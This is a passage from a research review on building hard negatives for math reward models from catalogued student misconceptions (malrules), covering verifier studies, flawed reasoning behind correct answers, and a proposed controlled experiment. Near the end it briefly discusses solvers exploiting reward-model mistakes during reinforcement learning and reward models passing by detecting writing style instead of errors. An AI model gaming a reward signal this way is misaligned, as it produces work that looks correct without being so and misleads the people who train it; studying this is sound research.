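With d = 0.3, that is 96.5% for a school problem it solves 95% of the time and 44% for an olympiad problem it solves 20% of the time. Doubling d to 0.6 raises the school-problem figure to only 98%, so the error's subtlety hardly matters when the problem is easy.

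Models rely on the correct answer when they have it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to difficult physics questions and identified the first false step in each flawed one. Eight language models then judged the solutions with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points on average. Qwen3-32B, which performed close to chance without the answer, flagged 96% with it, nearly as many as Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5. Comparing only the final answers with the correct ones would have classified the solutions better than any of the eight judges did without the answer.

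The answer was less helpful for locating the error. The judges identified the exact first false step in 26% of flawed solutions without the answer and 38% with it, and more of their flags fell after the true error. The shortcut therefore helps an outcome reward model more than a process reward model (PRM), which has to pick the right step. But a malrule solution often has only three or four steps, so the PRM has few to choose from.

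Not every reward model can take the shortcut of solving the problem itself. Some write out their reasoning before giving a score and can solve it along the way, but a typical PRM scores each step directly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved only 65.0% of MalruleLib's problems, and Llama-3.1-8B, a fifteenth of the size, solved 63.8%. Such a small gap suggests that faulty templates or overly strict answer matching, rather than the difficulty of the problems, caused many of the failures.

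### Right answers from wrong rules

Comparing final answers fails to detect an error when a wrong method gives the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate what they call a numerical coincidence.

If the digits of the numerator are a and b and those of the denominator are b and c, crossing out the b's works when

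(10a + b) / (10b + c) = a/c, or equivalently c(9a + b) = 10ab.

The rule gives the right value for four of the 360 fractions below 1 that have this form and no zero digits: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

A malrule library has a correct program and a faulty one for every problem, so a developer could search it for such coincidences. A script would run both programs on every permitted set of numbers and keep the cases where the answers match, which are the kind Do and colleagues removed from their MalruleLib data. For simple rules, algebra identifies these cases without a search, as the table shows for the digit rule and five of MalruleLib's malrules.

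| False rule | When it gives the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| √(a² + b²) = a + b, for a and b not negative | Only if a or b is 0 |
| Add fractions by adding numerators and adding denominators | Never, if both fractions are positive |
| aᵇ = a × b, for whole numbers above 1 | Only for 2² |
| Cross out a shared digit, as above | Four fractions |
| Surface area of a box = length × width × height | Ten boxes with whole-number sides |
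| The decimal with more digits is larger | Whenever that decimal really is larger |

One of the ten boxes appears among the published examples of MalruleLib's errors, apparently by accident. A storage container is 4 feet long, 8 feet wide and 8 feet tall, and the malrule gives its surface area as 4 × 8 × 8 = 256. The correct calculation is 2(32 + 32 + 64), which is also 256.

A wrong method that reaches the correct answer does not always give a usable negative. A pupil can get 16/64 = 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, but the equation is true, so a trace that contains only this line has no error to find. The malrule program would have to write out the method for the step to count as wrong.

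Changing the question avoids this difficulty. Suppose a problem asks which is larger, √(9 + 16) or 4, and the malrule answers:

1. √(9 + 16) = √9 + √16 = 7
2. 7 is more than 4, so the square root is larger.

The square root is 5, so line 1 is false but the conclusion is right. Comparisons, yes-or-no questions and counts all hide errors this way, because many values lead to the same answer. The same thing happened in one of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. A model wrongly concluded that two quantities were equal (they were about 11.79 and 11.85), but the question asked only how many such quantities were below 14. A developer could turn most numerical malrules into problems of this kind without searching for coincidences.

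Agreement on the answer may also make a judge overlook errors it could otherwise find. In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that those answers were correct. The judges flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they were given no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had found the exact first error without help, it now passed the solution. Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% to 19%.

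That experiment relied on false information. Flawed reasoning naturally reached an answer that really was correct in only 24 solutions. When judges knew the answer, the share of these solutions they flagged fell by 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty is large enough to include no effect. The safer conclusion is that knowing the answer doesn't help judges detect these errors.

### How often models reach right answers by bad reasoning

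Several studies have measured how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) had Claude judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct responses. One training example asks for the minimum number of weighings needed to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and draws conclusions from which side is heavier, although the two sides should not balance even if all the coins are genuine. It still gives the correct answer of two weighings.

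*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher rates, using an automatic score of reasoning quality. The table compares these rates with those from Zheng and colleagues, who had human experts mark the solutions in ProcessBench, and from Yeadon and colleagues, who combined labels from physicists and language models.

| Study | Solutions | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
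| --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K, grade-school problems | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench, olympiad-level problems | 32.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | Samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.3% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | GSM8K, three small models | 44% to 63% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics, three frontier models | 15.6% |

A difference between models is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two GSM8K figures. The automatic score probably counts as flaws many things that a human expert would accept. If so, flawed reasoning behind a correct answer is rare on school-level problems and common on harder ones.

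Many of the flaws are also harmless. Of the 24 correct physics answers whose solutions contained an error, only two depended on a faulty main argument. In the others, the model had repaired the error or made it in a side remark, or the answer did not depend on the faulty number. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to the 2026 AIME. Their panel of models flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution, 0.17 of them fatal, when the answer was right, and 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal, when it was wrong.

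Mang and colleagues studied why a bad argument so often ends in the right place. Four annotators examined solutions to competition problems by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had been trained with rewards for final answers. They sorted 131 flaws behind correct answers into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Using an operation without checking its conditions | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 |
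| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle step | 21 |
| Unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression that nothing earlier in the solution supports. To find out where these steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model had probably memorized some answers during training, though they describe the link as a correlation.

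A malrule program has no memorized answers, so it can't reproduce this cause. It could imitate the first three kinds in the table, which together make up 77 of the 131 cases.

Flawed solutions with correct answers are hard for at least some PRMs to detect. Ye and colleagues ranked responses with correct answers by their PRM scores and discarded the lower half, which removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. In Mang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 score of 0.38 for identifying such solutions, while a reward model that scored each solution against a list of criteria written for that problem reached 0.69. Neither study tested errors from a catalogue.

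### Solving a problem and finding the error

For solutions with wrong answers, a more direct way to test the main doubt is to check whether models find errors more easily in problems they can solve. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six language models math problems with wrong solutions and asked them to find the first wrong step in each. They used 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 solutions from PRM800K, whose problems are harder. The table shows the results when the models were not given a reference solution.

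| Model | Solves grade-school problems | Finds the error | Solves PRM800K problems | Finds the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 54.5% | 76.2% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.2% | 49.9% | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 83.1% | 45.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% |
| Random guess | – | 18.3% | – | 9.5% |

Of these three models, Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved the most PRM800K problems but found the fewest errors in them. Across all models and prompts, solving a given problem was only weakly related to finding the error in it.

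Solution length explains part of the gap between the two sets. The grade-school solutions average 5.9 steps and the PRM800K solutions average 13.3, so a random guess is right about twice as often on the first set. After a standard correction for guessing, GPT-4o's scores become 44% and 33%. The remaining difference could come from harder mathematics or subtler errors.

Language models wrote the solutions in both sets, although Srivatsa and colleagues call them student solutions. The grade-school set comes from *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), which reuses MathDial. For each problem, MathDial sampled 50 solutions from GPT-3.5 and chose the most common wrong one. This favours mistakes that the model made repeatedly, which are a little more like misconceptions than slips. The annotations give the first wrong step in each solution, a description of the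 mistake and one of seven error types.

When the writer had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, whereas their guesses about calculation errors were as often too early as too late. A misconception about what a question means may therefore be harder to locate than a false arithmetic rule, which produces an error at a specific line.

Giving GPT-4o a reference solution raised its accuracy on the grade-school set only from 54.5% to 63.6%, so it often identified the wrong step even with the correct answer and working available. This weakens the main doubt for PRMs but not for outcome models, because every solution in the test was wrong and the models only had to locate the error.

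### Verifiers in 2026

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones are much better. In the blind part of a test by Yeadon and colleagues, Fable 5 flagged 73% of flawed physics solutions and 4% of sound ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 77% of flawed solutions and 18% of sound ones.

Proofs remain difficult to verify. The second half of AdvancedMathBench (Kong et al., July 2026) consists of 888 model-written proofs with expert verdicts. A verifier gets full credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its explanation also agrees with the experts'. The final score combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs in the same way as ProcessBench's F1 score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, at 65.1, accepting 78.1% of valid proofs and rejecting 55.8% of invalid ones for a sound reason. GPT-5.5 scored 64.9. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 93.8% of valid proofs but rejected only 35.0% of invalid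 ones for a sound reason.

Kong and colleagues also compared proving with checking on 31 problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark. Across eleven models, better provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones. Proving skill had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the overall score.

The 0.78 and the weak relationship that Srivatsa and colleagues found can both be true because they measure different things. The first is about whether stronger models are better at catching errors in general, and the second is about whether a model that solves a particular problem will find the error in a solution to it. A developer can therefore expect misconception items to get easier as reward models improve, but can't assume that a given model will locate the error in every problem it can solve.

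Even a good verifier adds little when the generator rarely fails. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had language models check each step of a solution and withhold the answer if they could not certify it. On problems from the 2025 AIME, certified answers were correct 46 percentage points more often than unfiltered ones, though the system answered only 21% of attempts. On MATH-500, where the solvers were already nearly perfect, the gain was at most 5 points, and coverage fell by 13 to 27 points. The benefit of hard negatives from school mathematics would be limited in the same way if developers used the reward model only on school problems.

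### False alarms on unusual but valid work

A reward model can look good at finding errors simply because it rejects anything unfamiliar. In August 2026, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this on linear equations. The usual way to solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 begins by subtracting 2x from both sides. An equally valid solution doubles both sides first:

1. 8x + 14 = 4x − 10
2. 4x = −24
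3. x = −6

They also made "tricky" solutions, which contain a false step but end in the correct answer. In one, the second line is 4x = −22, but the last is still x = −6. A program using exact arithmetic confirmed every label. The table shows how often three open models judged the reasoning invalid.

| Model | Valid, usual method | Valid, unusual method | Tricky, usual method | Tricky, unusual method |
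| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 98.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 84.2% |

The models mostly caught false steps behind a correct answer when the solution used the usual method. With unusual methods, all three rejected valid solutions slightly more often than flawed ones, so their verdicts did not help tell the two apart.

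The good results on the usual method may not carry over to misconceptions. A tricky solution contradicts itself, because 4x = −22 gives x = −5.5, not −6. But in the comparison of √(9 + 16) with 4, everything after the false step follows from it, so a model has to recognise that the rule is false.

Larger models have a milder version of the same problem. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

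Training can reduce these false alarms, but the results vary by model. Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned each model on explanations refined by Gemini. GPT-OSS 20B then accepted 94.7% of valid unusual solutions, up from 24.4%, but caught fewer tricky flawed solutions (56.7%, down from 72.0%). Phi-4-Reasoning improved on both measures, to 93.6% and 99.7%, while Qwen3-14B accepted nearly everything. They trained each version only once. They also used the same kinds of unusual step in training and testing, so the models may have learned those steps rather than a general standard of validity.

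Kong and colleagues had to balance the data for their own verifier too. Adding more of the difficult proofs that experts had marked, most of them invalid, raised its rejection of invalid proofs from 72.1% to 79.8% but lowered its acceptance of valid ones from 66.1% to 56.8%. Adding 1,200 repaired, correct proofs raised acceptance to 81.4% and lowered rejection to 77.0%. This is another reason to train on valid steps that resemble each malrule, such as 26/65 = (2 × 13)/(5 × 13) = 2/5 for the digit rule, where cancelling the thirteens is valid.

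### Which items are likely to be hard

An ordinary malrule solution, such as the one that gets 124 for 408 − 384, is probably easy to detect for any reward model that reasons before it scores. It could be hard for a small PRM that scores each step directly, especially where every line is true on its own. The Qwen PRM that missed most of the incorrect steps on PRMBench is a plausible example, though those steps came from GPT-4o, not pupils.

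Malrule solutions with correct answers should be hardest for outcome reward models to detect. Labels based on final answers mark these solutions as correct, so more training on such labels would make the problem worse. PRMs are more likely to catch them, but the results from Ye and colleagues and from Mang and colleagues suggest that many PRMs would still score them too high. Frontier judges may well reject a false rule that is written out in full. The fraction 16/64 is a poor test for these judges because it is a famous curiosity that they have probably seen in training. The comparison problems would be less familiar and just as simple to generate.

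A third group embeds malrules in problems that the reward model cannot solve. These items could challenge the strongest reward models, because a model has no answer of its own to compare with the solution's and may have to find one elementary error among the dozen or more steps of a long proof. They also take the most work to make, since MalruleLib has no templates for them.

These are predictions, because no published study appears to have measured how reward models score malrule solutions. A simple test would be to write three flawed solutions for each malrule, along with a similar-looking valid solution for each. One flawed solution would reach a wrong answer to a short problem, one would reach the right answer to a short problem, and one would contain the same false step in a longer problem. The difference in score between each flawed solution and its valid counterpart would show which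 items are hard negatives for a particular reward model. Rejecting both solutions would not improve a model's result.

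## Robustness: whether the training transfers to other errors

A reward model trained on malrules might learn to check whether each step is mathematically valid, or only to recognise those malrules. If it learned to check validity, gaps in the catalogues would matter much less, because training on errors such as √(a² + b²) = a + b could also help it catch a misapplied theorem.

A repeat literature search in late 2026 still found no experiment that compares reward models trained on catalogued misconceptions with ones trained on the rival sources. The closest papers use student errors for other purposes. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) generates worked errors from a taxonomy of student mistakes for education researchers and test designers. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) trains a reward model, but the model scores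 a tutor's reply to a mistake, not the solution containing it. Chen and colleagues suggest fine-tuning language models on MalruleLib's traces to model students.

Some transfer happens between other kinds of error. Chi and Wang's logic puzzles helped a little with mathematics, and Juneja and colleagues' adversarial training helped most on unfamiliar problems. But the most careful study of inserted errors, which trained solvers, suggests otherwise.

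### Solvers that miss their own errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small language models to notice and fix mistakes while solving a problem. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and filling in a 4 × 4 Sudoku. For each model and task, they trained one version on only correct solutions and another on a mix where a fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors.

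In a solution to 1234 × 5678, for example, the program changed the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252. The next line was "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum. The models learned to produce those last two lines but not the error.

To make the errors realistic, Wu and colleagues looked at the mistakes that trained models made in multiplication, then wrote a program that produces six kinds, such as a missed carry or a changed digit. To test the program, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors and had it generate 10,000 errors at the point where each solution first went wrong. It reproduced 95% to 99% of the natural errors exactly, depending on the model.

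The researchers then cut solutions off just after the first error and had the models continue them. The table shows how often the models trained on inserted errors flagged a mistake. The natural errors came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | After an inserted error | After a natural error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
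| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the model corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it often repeated the same wrong number. Training on inserted errors raised overall accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the three models and nothing for the third.

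The problem may arise because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding Sudoku, where anyone can check a move by looking at its row, column and box. The problem persisted, so they attribute it to a mismatch between the inserted errors and the errors the models make themselves.

This is puzzling at first, since the program could reproduce nearly all of the natural errors. But a training set also determines where errors fall. The chance that it contains error e at step c is

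P(c) × P(e | c),

and the coverage test only examined the second factor. The program chose steps at random, so most inserted errors replaced a step that the model would have got right, and the wrong number must have looked surprising. A model's own errors fall on the steps where it finds the wrong number most likely. Wu and colleagues suspect something similar, because the models so often repeated the original error.

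### How far this applies to reward models

The result gives serious reason to doubt that a good list of errors is enough. It applies less directly to a reward model, which usually judges another model's work. The judge may rate an error as unlikely even when the solver rates it as likely. This protection is weaker if the developer builds both from the same base model, because they may miss the same errors.

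The models also had to interrupt their own solution to report a mistake, whereas a process reward model (PRM) scores every step and the developer can adjust the threshold. A solver might therefore detect a mistake without reporting it. Sampling the answers more randomly should bring out some mistakes detected with moderate confidence, but it did not significantly change how often Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3 reported one.

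Malrules have an advantage over these inserted errors because they place errors on the steps that pupils find hard. For example, a borrowing malrule produces an error only where a column requires borrowing. It is uncertain whether models find the same steps hard, and the modest overlap between students' and models' wrong answers suggests that they often don't.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition problems, some of which came with a flawed first step that the model had to overcome. On 100 new problems with flawed first steps, it answered 24% correctly, compared with 19% for a model trained without flawed steps.

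The standard error of that 5-point difference is about 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. At these accuracies, a reliable test would need about 1,050 problems for each model. The flawed steps in the test were also much like those in training, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about whether the training transfers to natural errors.

### Whose solutions the reward model learns from

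The nearest controlled comparison for reward models themselves comes from Meta. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to judge whether solutions were correct. They trained three judges with the same recipe, changing only which model had written the solutions. Each judge supplied the rewards for training a much smaller solver, Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the solver's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training with each judge. Its accuracy before this training was 35.2%.

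| Who wrote the judge's training solutions | Solver's accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| The solver itself, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Nobody (judge without special training) | 41.9% |

Each of the three trained judges improved at judging new solutions from the model whose solutions it had learned from. But the two that learned from models other than the solver were slightly less useful to the solver than a judge with no special training. If natural errors from another language model transfer this badly, errors from schoolchildren could well transfer worse.

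The averages make this evidence look stronger than it is, though. Nearly all the advantage from using the solver's own solutions comes from two of the five competitions, each with about 30 problems. On the other three, the judges trained on other models' solutions did about as well. The correct solutions changed along with the wrong ones, so the judges may have had trouble with the solver's style rather than its errors.

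Larger judges may also be less sensitive to where their training data comes from. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of code verifiers, finds that training on a fixed dataset left a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier below chance but was competitive at larger sizes. It compared this with training the verifier on its own fresh judgements, which is a separate matter from whose solutions the verifier judges. The result is still a good reason to compare negatives at more than one model size.

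### Whether naming the kind of error helps

Each malrule has a name, so a developer could train a reward model to identify the false rule as well as reject the step. This might help the model learn to recognize the error itself rather than the surface features of wrong steps.

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, tested a much coarser version of this idea. Their PathFinder-PRM first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation or misused formula, and whether it is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps. It then scores the step with these two predictions as input. The training data has about 400,000 solutions, mostly from PRM800K, and a language model added the error types.

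To test whether the error types mattered, Pala and colleagues trained another version that, before scoring a step, predicts only whether it contains any error.

| Test | With two error types | With one general type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench, average F1 score | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| PRMBench, overall score | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| Choosing among eight candidates for each step, accuracy | 48.3% | 45.4% |

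The gain on ProcessBench is the most convincing because it appears on all four parts and is larger on the two olympiad-level ones. Almost all of the apparently bigger gain in choosing steps comes from six extra correct answers on two small competition sets. On PRMBench, the general version scored slightly higher (66.9 against 66.3) at detecting "domain inconsistency", the error type closest to a misconception.

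Naming errors therefore seems to help a little, but it is unclear whether finer labels would help more. When Li and colleagues trained a single PRM to name six types of inserted error, it did no better than one trained only to tell correct from incorrect. Nobody appears to have tried labels as specific as individual malrules.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, provide a useful model for testing transfer between types of error. Their scorer judges the steps that a language model using software tools takes after an earlier mistake. They planted four kinds of earlier mistake, trained the scorer on three and tested it on the fourth. Leaving one type out of training lowered AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct step above a random wrong one, by at most 0.025. Leaving out two types lowered it by at most 0.032.

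The transfer is good, but the smallest test group had only ten wrong steps, and all four kinds of mistake were planted. Wu and colleagues found their sharp drop when they moved from planted errors to natural ones, and this test had no natural errors.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct experiment would train the same base model several times on the same correct solutions and the same number of wrong ones, changing only where the wrong solutions come from.

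| Version | Where its wrong solutions come from |
| --- | --- |
| Malrules | Programs that carry out documented misconceptions |
| Written misconceptions | A language model that applies the same misconceptions from descriptions |
| Natural errors | Failed attempts by the solver that the reward model will judge |
| Manufactured errors | Edits to correct solutions, or an adversarial generator |
| Invented rules | Programs that carry out false rules no student is known to follow |
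| Mixture | Equal parts of the other five |

The experimenters should also test the base model without this training, because an untrained judge beat two of the three trained ones at Meta.

Keeping the correct solutions fixed isolates the effect of the negatives. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for solvers, using the same correct solutions to 16,254 problems in each version. Adding nearly correct wrong solutions raised average accuracy by 2.0 points, while adding clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.5. Each version had only one training run, but the results suggest that the type of negative can matter even when everything else stays the same.

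All versions would need wrong solutions to the same problems. Natural errors are hard to collect because strong models rarely fail at school mathematics, but a small model would fail often enough. One language model could then rewrite every solution, correct or wrong, in the same style, followed by a check that the errors are still there.

The labels also need to be equally accurate. If natural errors had noisier labels than malrule errors, training on malrules could give better results for that reason alone. Cheap, accurate labels are an advantage of malrules, but that advantage should be measured in a separate comparison that gives each source the same budget instead of the same number of examples.

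### Rules that no student follows

Malrules describe errors that people actually make, and a program can apply them consistently and mark where each error begins. If malrules beat edited solutions, either property could be the reason. Invented rules have only the second property, so comparing malrules with them would help separate the two explanations.

One malrule is √(a² + b²) = a + b, and a matching invented rule could be √(a² + b²) = 2a − b. For f(x) = √(x² + 25) at x = 8, the malrule gives 13 and the invented rule gives 11, while the correct answer is about 9.43. Both errors occur on the same line of the solution, and the later steps follow from each in the same way.

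An invented rule needs the same checks as a malrule. The rule 2a − b gives the right answer, 5, when a is 4 and b is 3, so the program would have to exclude every case where 3a = 4b.

It is also hard to be sure that no student follows a rule. VanLehn added six bugs to describe his computer model's output, and then found them in pupils' tests. The experimenters could show each invented rule to several teachers and search the catalogues for it, but they could establish at most that no student is known to follow it.

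The malrules and the invented rules should be about equally hard for the base model before training. The rule 2a − b looks arbitrary, whereas a + b resembles many valid steps, so a reward model might already reject the invented rule and learn little from it. The experimenters could generate more invented rules than they need and keep those whose initial scores match the malrules'. Without this step, malrules might do better only because their errors were harder.

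### Testing on errors the model has not seen

Holding out some malrules would show whether the reward model has learned more than the list of malrules it was trained on. The experimenters could divide the 101 malrules into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, repeating until each group has been the test group once. Overlapping malrules should go in the same group, so that the model isn't trained on a general rule about distributing powers and roots and then tested on a special case of it. Each invented rule should go in the same group as the malrule it matches.

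Unseen templates are an easier test, because the false rule appeared in training and only the type of problem is new. This test would have to exclude the 24 malrules that have only one template.

The most important test for a developer is performance on errors that models make naturally. The test set should include fresh solutions from current models, since parts of ProcessBench are close to saturated. Experimenters should report results for school-level and olympiad-level problems separately, because a malrule-trained model might improve on only one.

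Every test needs correct solutions as well as flawed ones, because a reward model that rejects too much can look excellent on flawed solutions alone. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted solutions but also rejected 39.2% of correct ones. When Aggarwal and colleagues used the same reward model to train their solver, average accuracy rose by less than one point.

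The last test should be reinforcement learning, with each reward model training a copy of the same solver, because a solver can find and exploit reward model mistakes that a fixed test set misses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares verifiers that make random mistakes with ones that make systematic mistakes. A reward model that always accepts a particular false rule makes a systematic mistake, so it rewards the same error every time, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples.

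A difference between the final solvers would still need careful interpretation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that swapping verifiers changes both the number and the kind of mistakes. Each verifier also ends up judging the output of a different solver. To compare the reward models fairly, the experimenters could save solutions from every solver during training and have each reward model score them all.

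### Checking for stylistic cues

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that process reward models respond more reliably to fluency than to logic. The reward model could therefore succeed in training by detecting how the wrong solutions are written rather than their errors.

The malrule solution to 408 − 384 shows why this works. Its lines are 8 − 4 = 4, 10 − 8 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which give 124. The same lines are a correct solution to 508 − 384. Nobody can tell whether they are right without seeing the problem, so a classifier that beats chance on such solutions without seeing it must be using something other than the mathematics.

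Hiding the problem isn't enough for some malrules. The line √(x² + 25) = √x² + √25 is visibly false on its own, so a classifier could reject it for a good reason. For malrules like this, the experimenters would also have to mask the formulas, leaving only the surrounding words and layout.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applies such a check to one method for detecting whether a model has trained on a particular text. The method compared real text with synthetic text, but a classifier that saw only the words could already tell the two apart. The method was therefore mostly detecting synthetic writing rather than what the model had trained on.

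A cue that a classifier can detect may still be harmless. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a detectable difference in synthetic training data that had no measurable effect on the trained model's reliance on shortcuts, and recommends following the classifier with a direct intervention. The experimenters could rewrite some correct solutions to include the cue and check whether those solutions' scores fall. For borrowing malrules, they could avoid the problem by training on pairs like 408 − 384 and 508 − 384, where the same solution text is wrong for the first problem but right for the second.

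### How many items the test needs

Suppose the reward models judge about 70% of items correctly and the experimenters want to detect a difference of 3 points. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent items for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,700.

Here p is the accuracy and d is the difference. MalruleLib could generate this many items in moments, but they would not be independent. A reward model that misses one example of a malrule will probably miss others. If there are m items for each malrule, and the correlation between results on items from the same malrule is ρ, then n items are worth only

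n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Spreading 3,700 items over 101 malrules gives about 37 for each. With ρ = 0.1, the denominator is about 4.6, and the 3,700 items are worth about 810. That is enough to detect a difference of about 6.4 points, not 3.

Generating more items per malrule hardly helps, because however large m becomes, 101 malrules can never provide more information than 101 / 0.1 = 1,010 independent items. Reaching 3,700 would take at least 370 malrules, or about 700 with ten items each. Eedi's 2,587 tagged misconceptions could provide the extra malrules, but someone would have to turn several hundred of them into reliable programs. The correlation of 0.1 is also an assumption. A small pilot study could measure it, and if it turned out higher, the test would need even more malrules.

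The experimenters can recover some precision by giving every version the same items and comparing verdicts item by item. If two reward models' verdicts differ on 20% of the items, the required number of independent items falls from 3,700 to about 1,700. 810 independent items would then be enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points, if the item-by-item differences are no more strongly correlated within a malrule than the verdicts are.

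Adding test items doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same version differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between single runs of two versions has a standard error of 1.4 points from this source alone. Five runs of each version would reduce it to about 0.6, but with six versions, five groups of malrules and two model sizes, that would require a lot of training. A sensible first study could include only malrules, invented rules and natural errors.

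### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Malrules beat equally hard invented rules on natural errors | It matters that people make these errors |
| Malrules and invented rules tie, and both beat edits | Consistent, well-labelled errors help, whether or not anyone makes them |
| Malrules help on unseen templates but not unseen malrules | The reward model has learned particular false rules |
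| Malrules help on unseen malrules but not natural errors | It has learned about school errors in general, which could help a tutoring system |
| Written misconceptions do as well as malrules | Programming the rules is unnecessary |
| The mixture beats every single source | The sources teach different things |
| A version catches more errors but rejects many more correct solutions | It may have become stricter without judging better |
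| A version does better on test sets but not in reinforcement learning | The solver finds weaknesses that the test sets missed |

If invented rules worked as well as malrules, that would be the most surprising outcome for people who value the education research. But it would help developers, because they could invent as many rules as they liked, at any level of mathematics, without first finding a study of students who follow them.

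Even if training on natural errors works better than training on malrules when the test errors are natural, as results from Wu and colleagues and Aggarwal and colleagues suggest, adding malrules to the natural errors could still help. Pala and colleagues found that adding about 50,000 solutions from a weaker model to PRM800K raised their PRM's ProcessBench score from 65.2 to 69.5, while adding 200,000 raised it only to 68.8. The added solutions differed from PRM800K in more than their errors, but a modest amount of data from a second source may be enough. The experimenters could test this by varying the share of malrules in the training data.

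If all the versions scored about the same, the conclusion would depend on the width of the confidence intervals for the differences between them. An interval from −1 to 1 point would justify choosing the cheapest source. An interval from −6 to 6, which is roughly what one run on 101 malrules might give, would be too wide to justify that choice.
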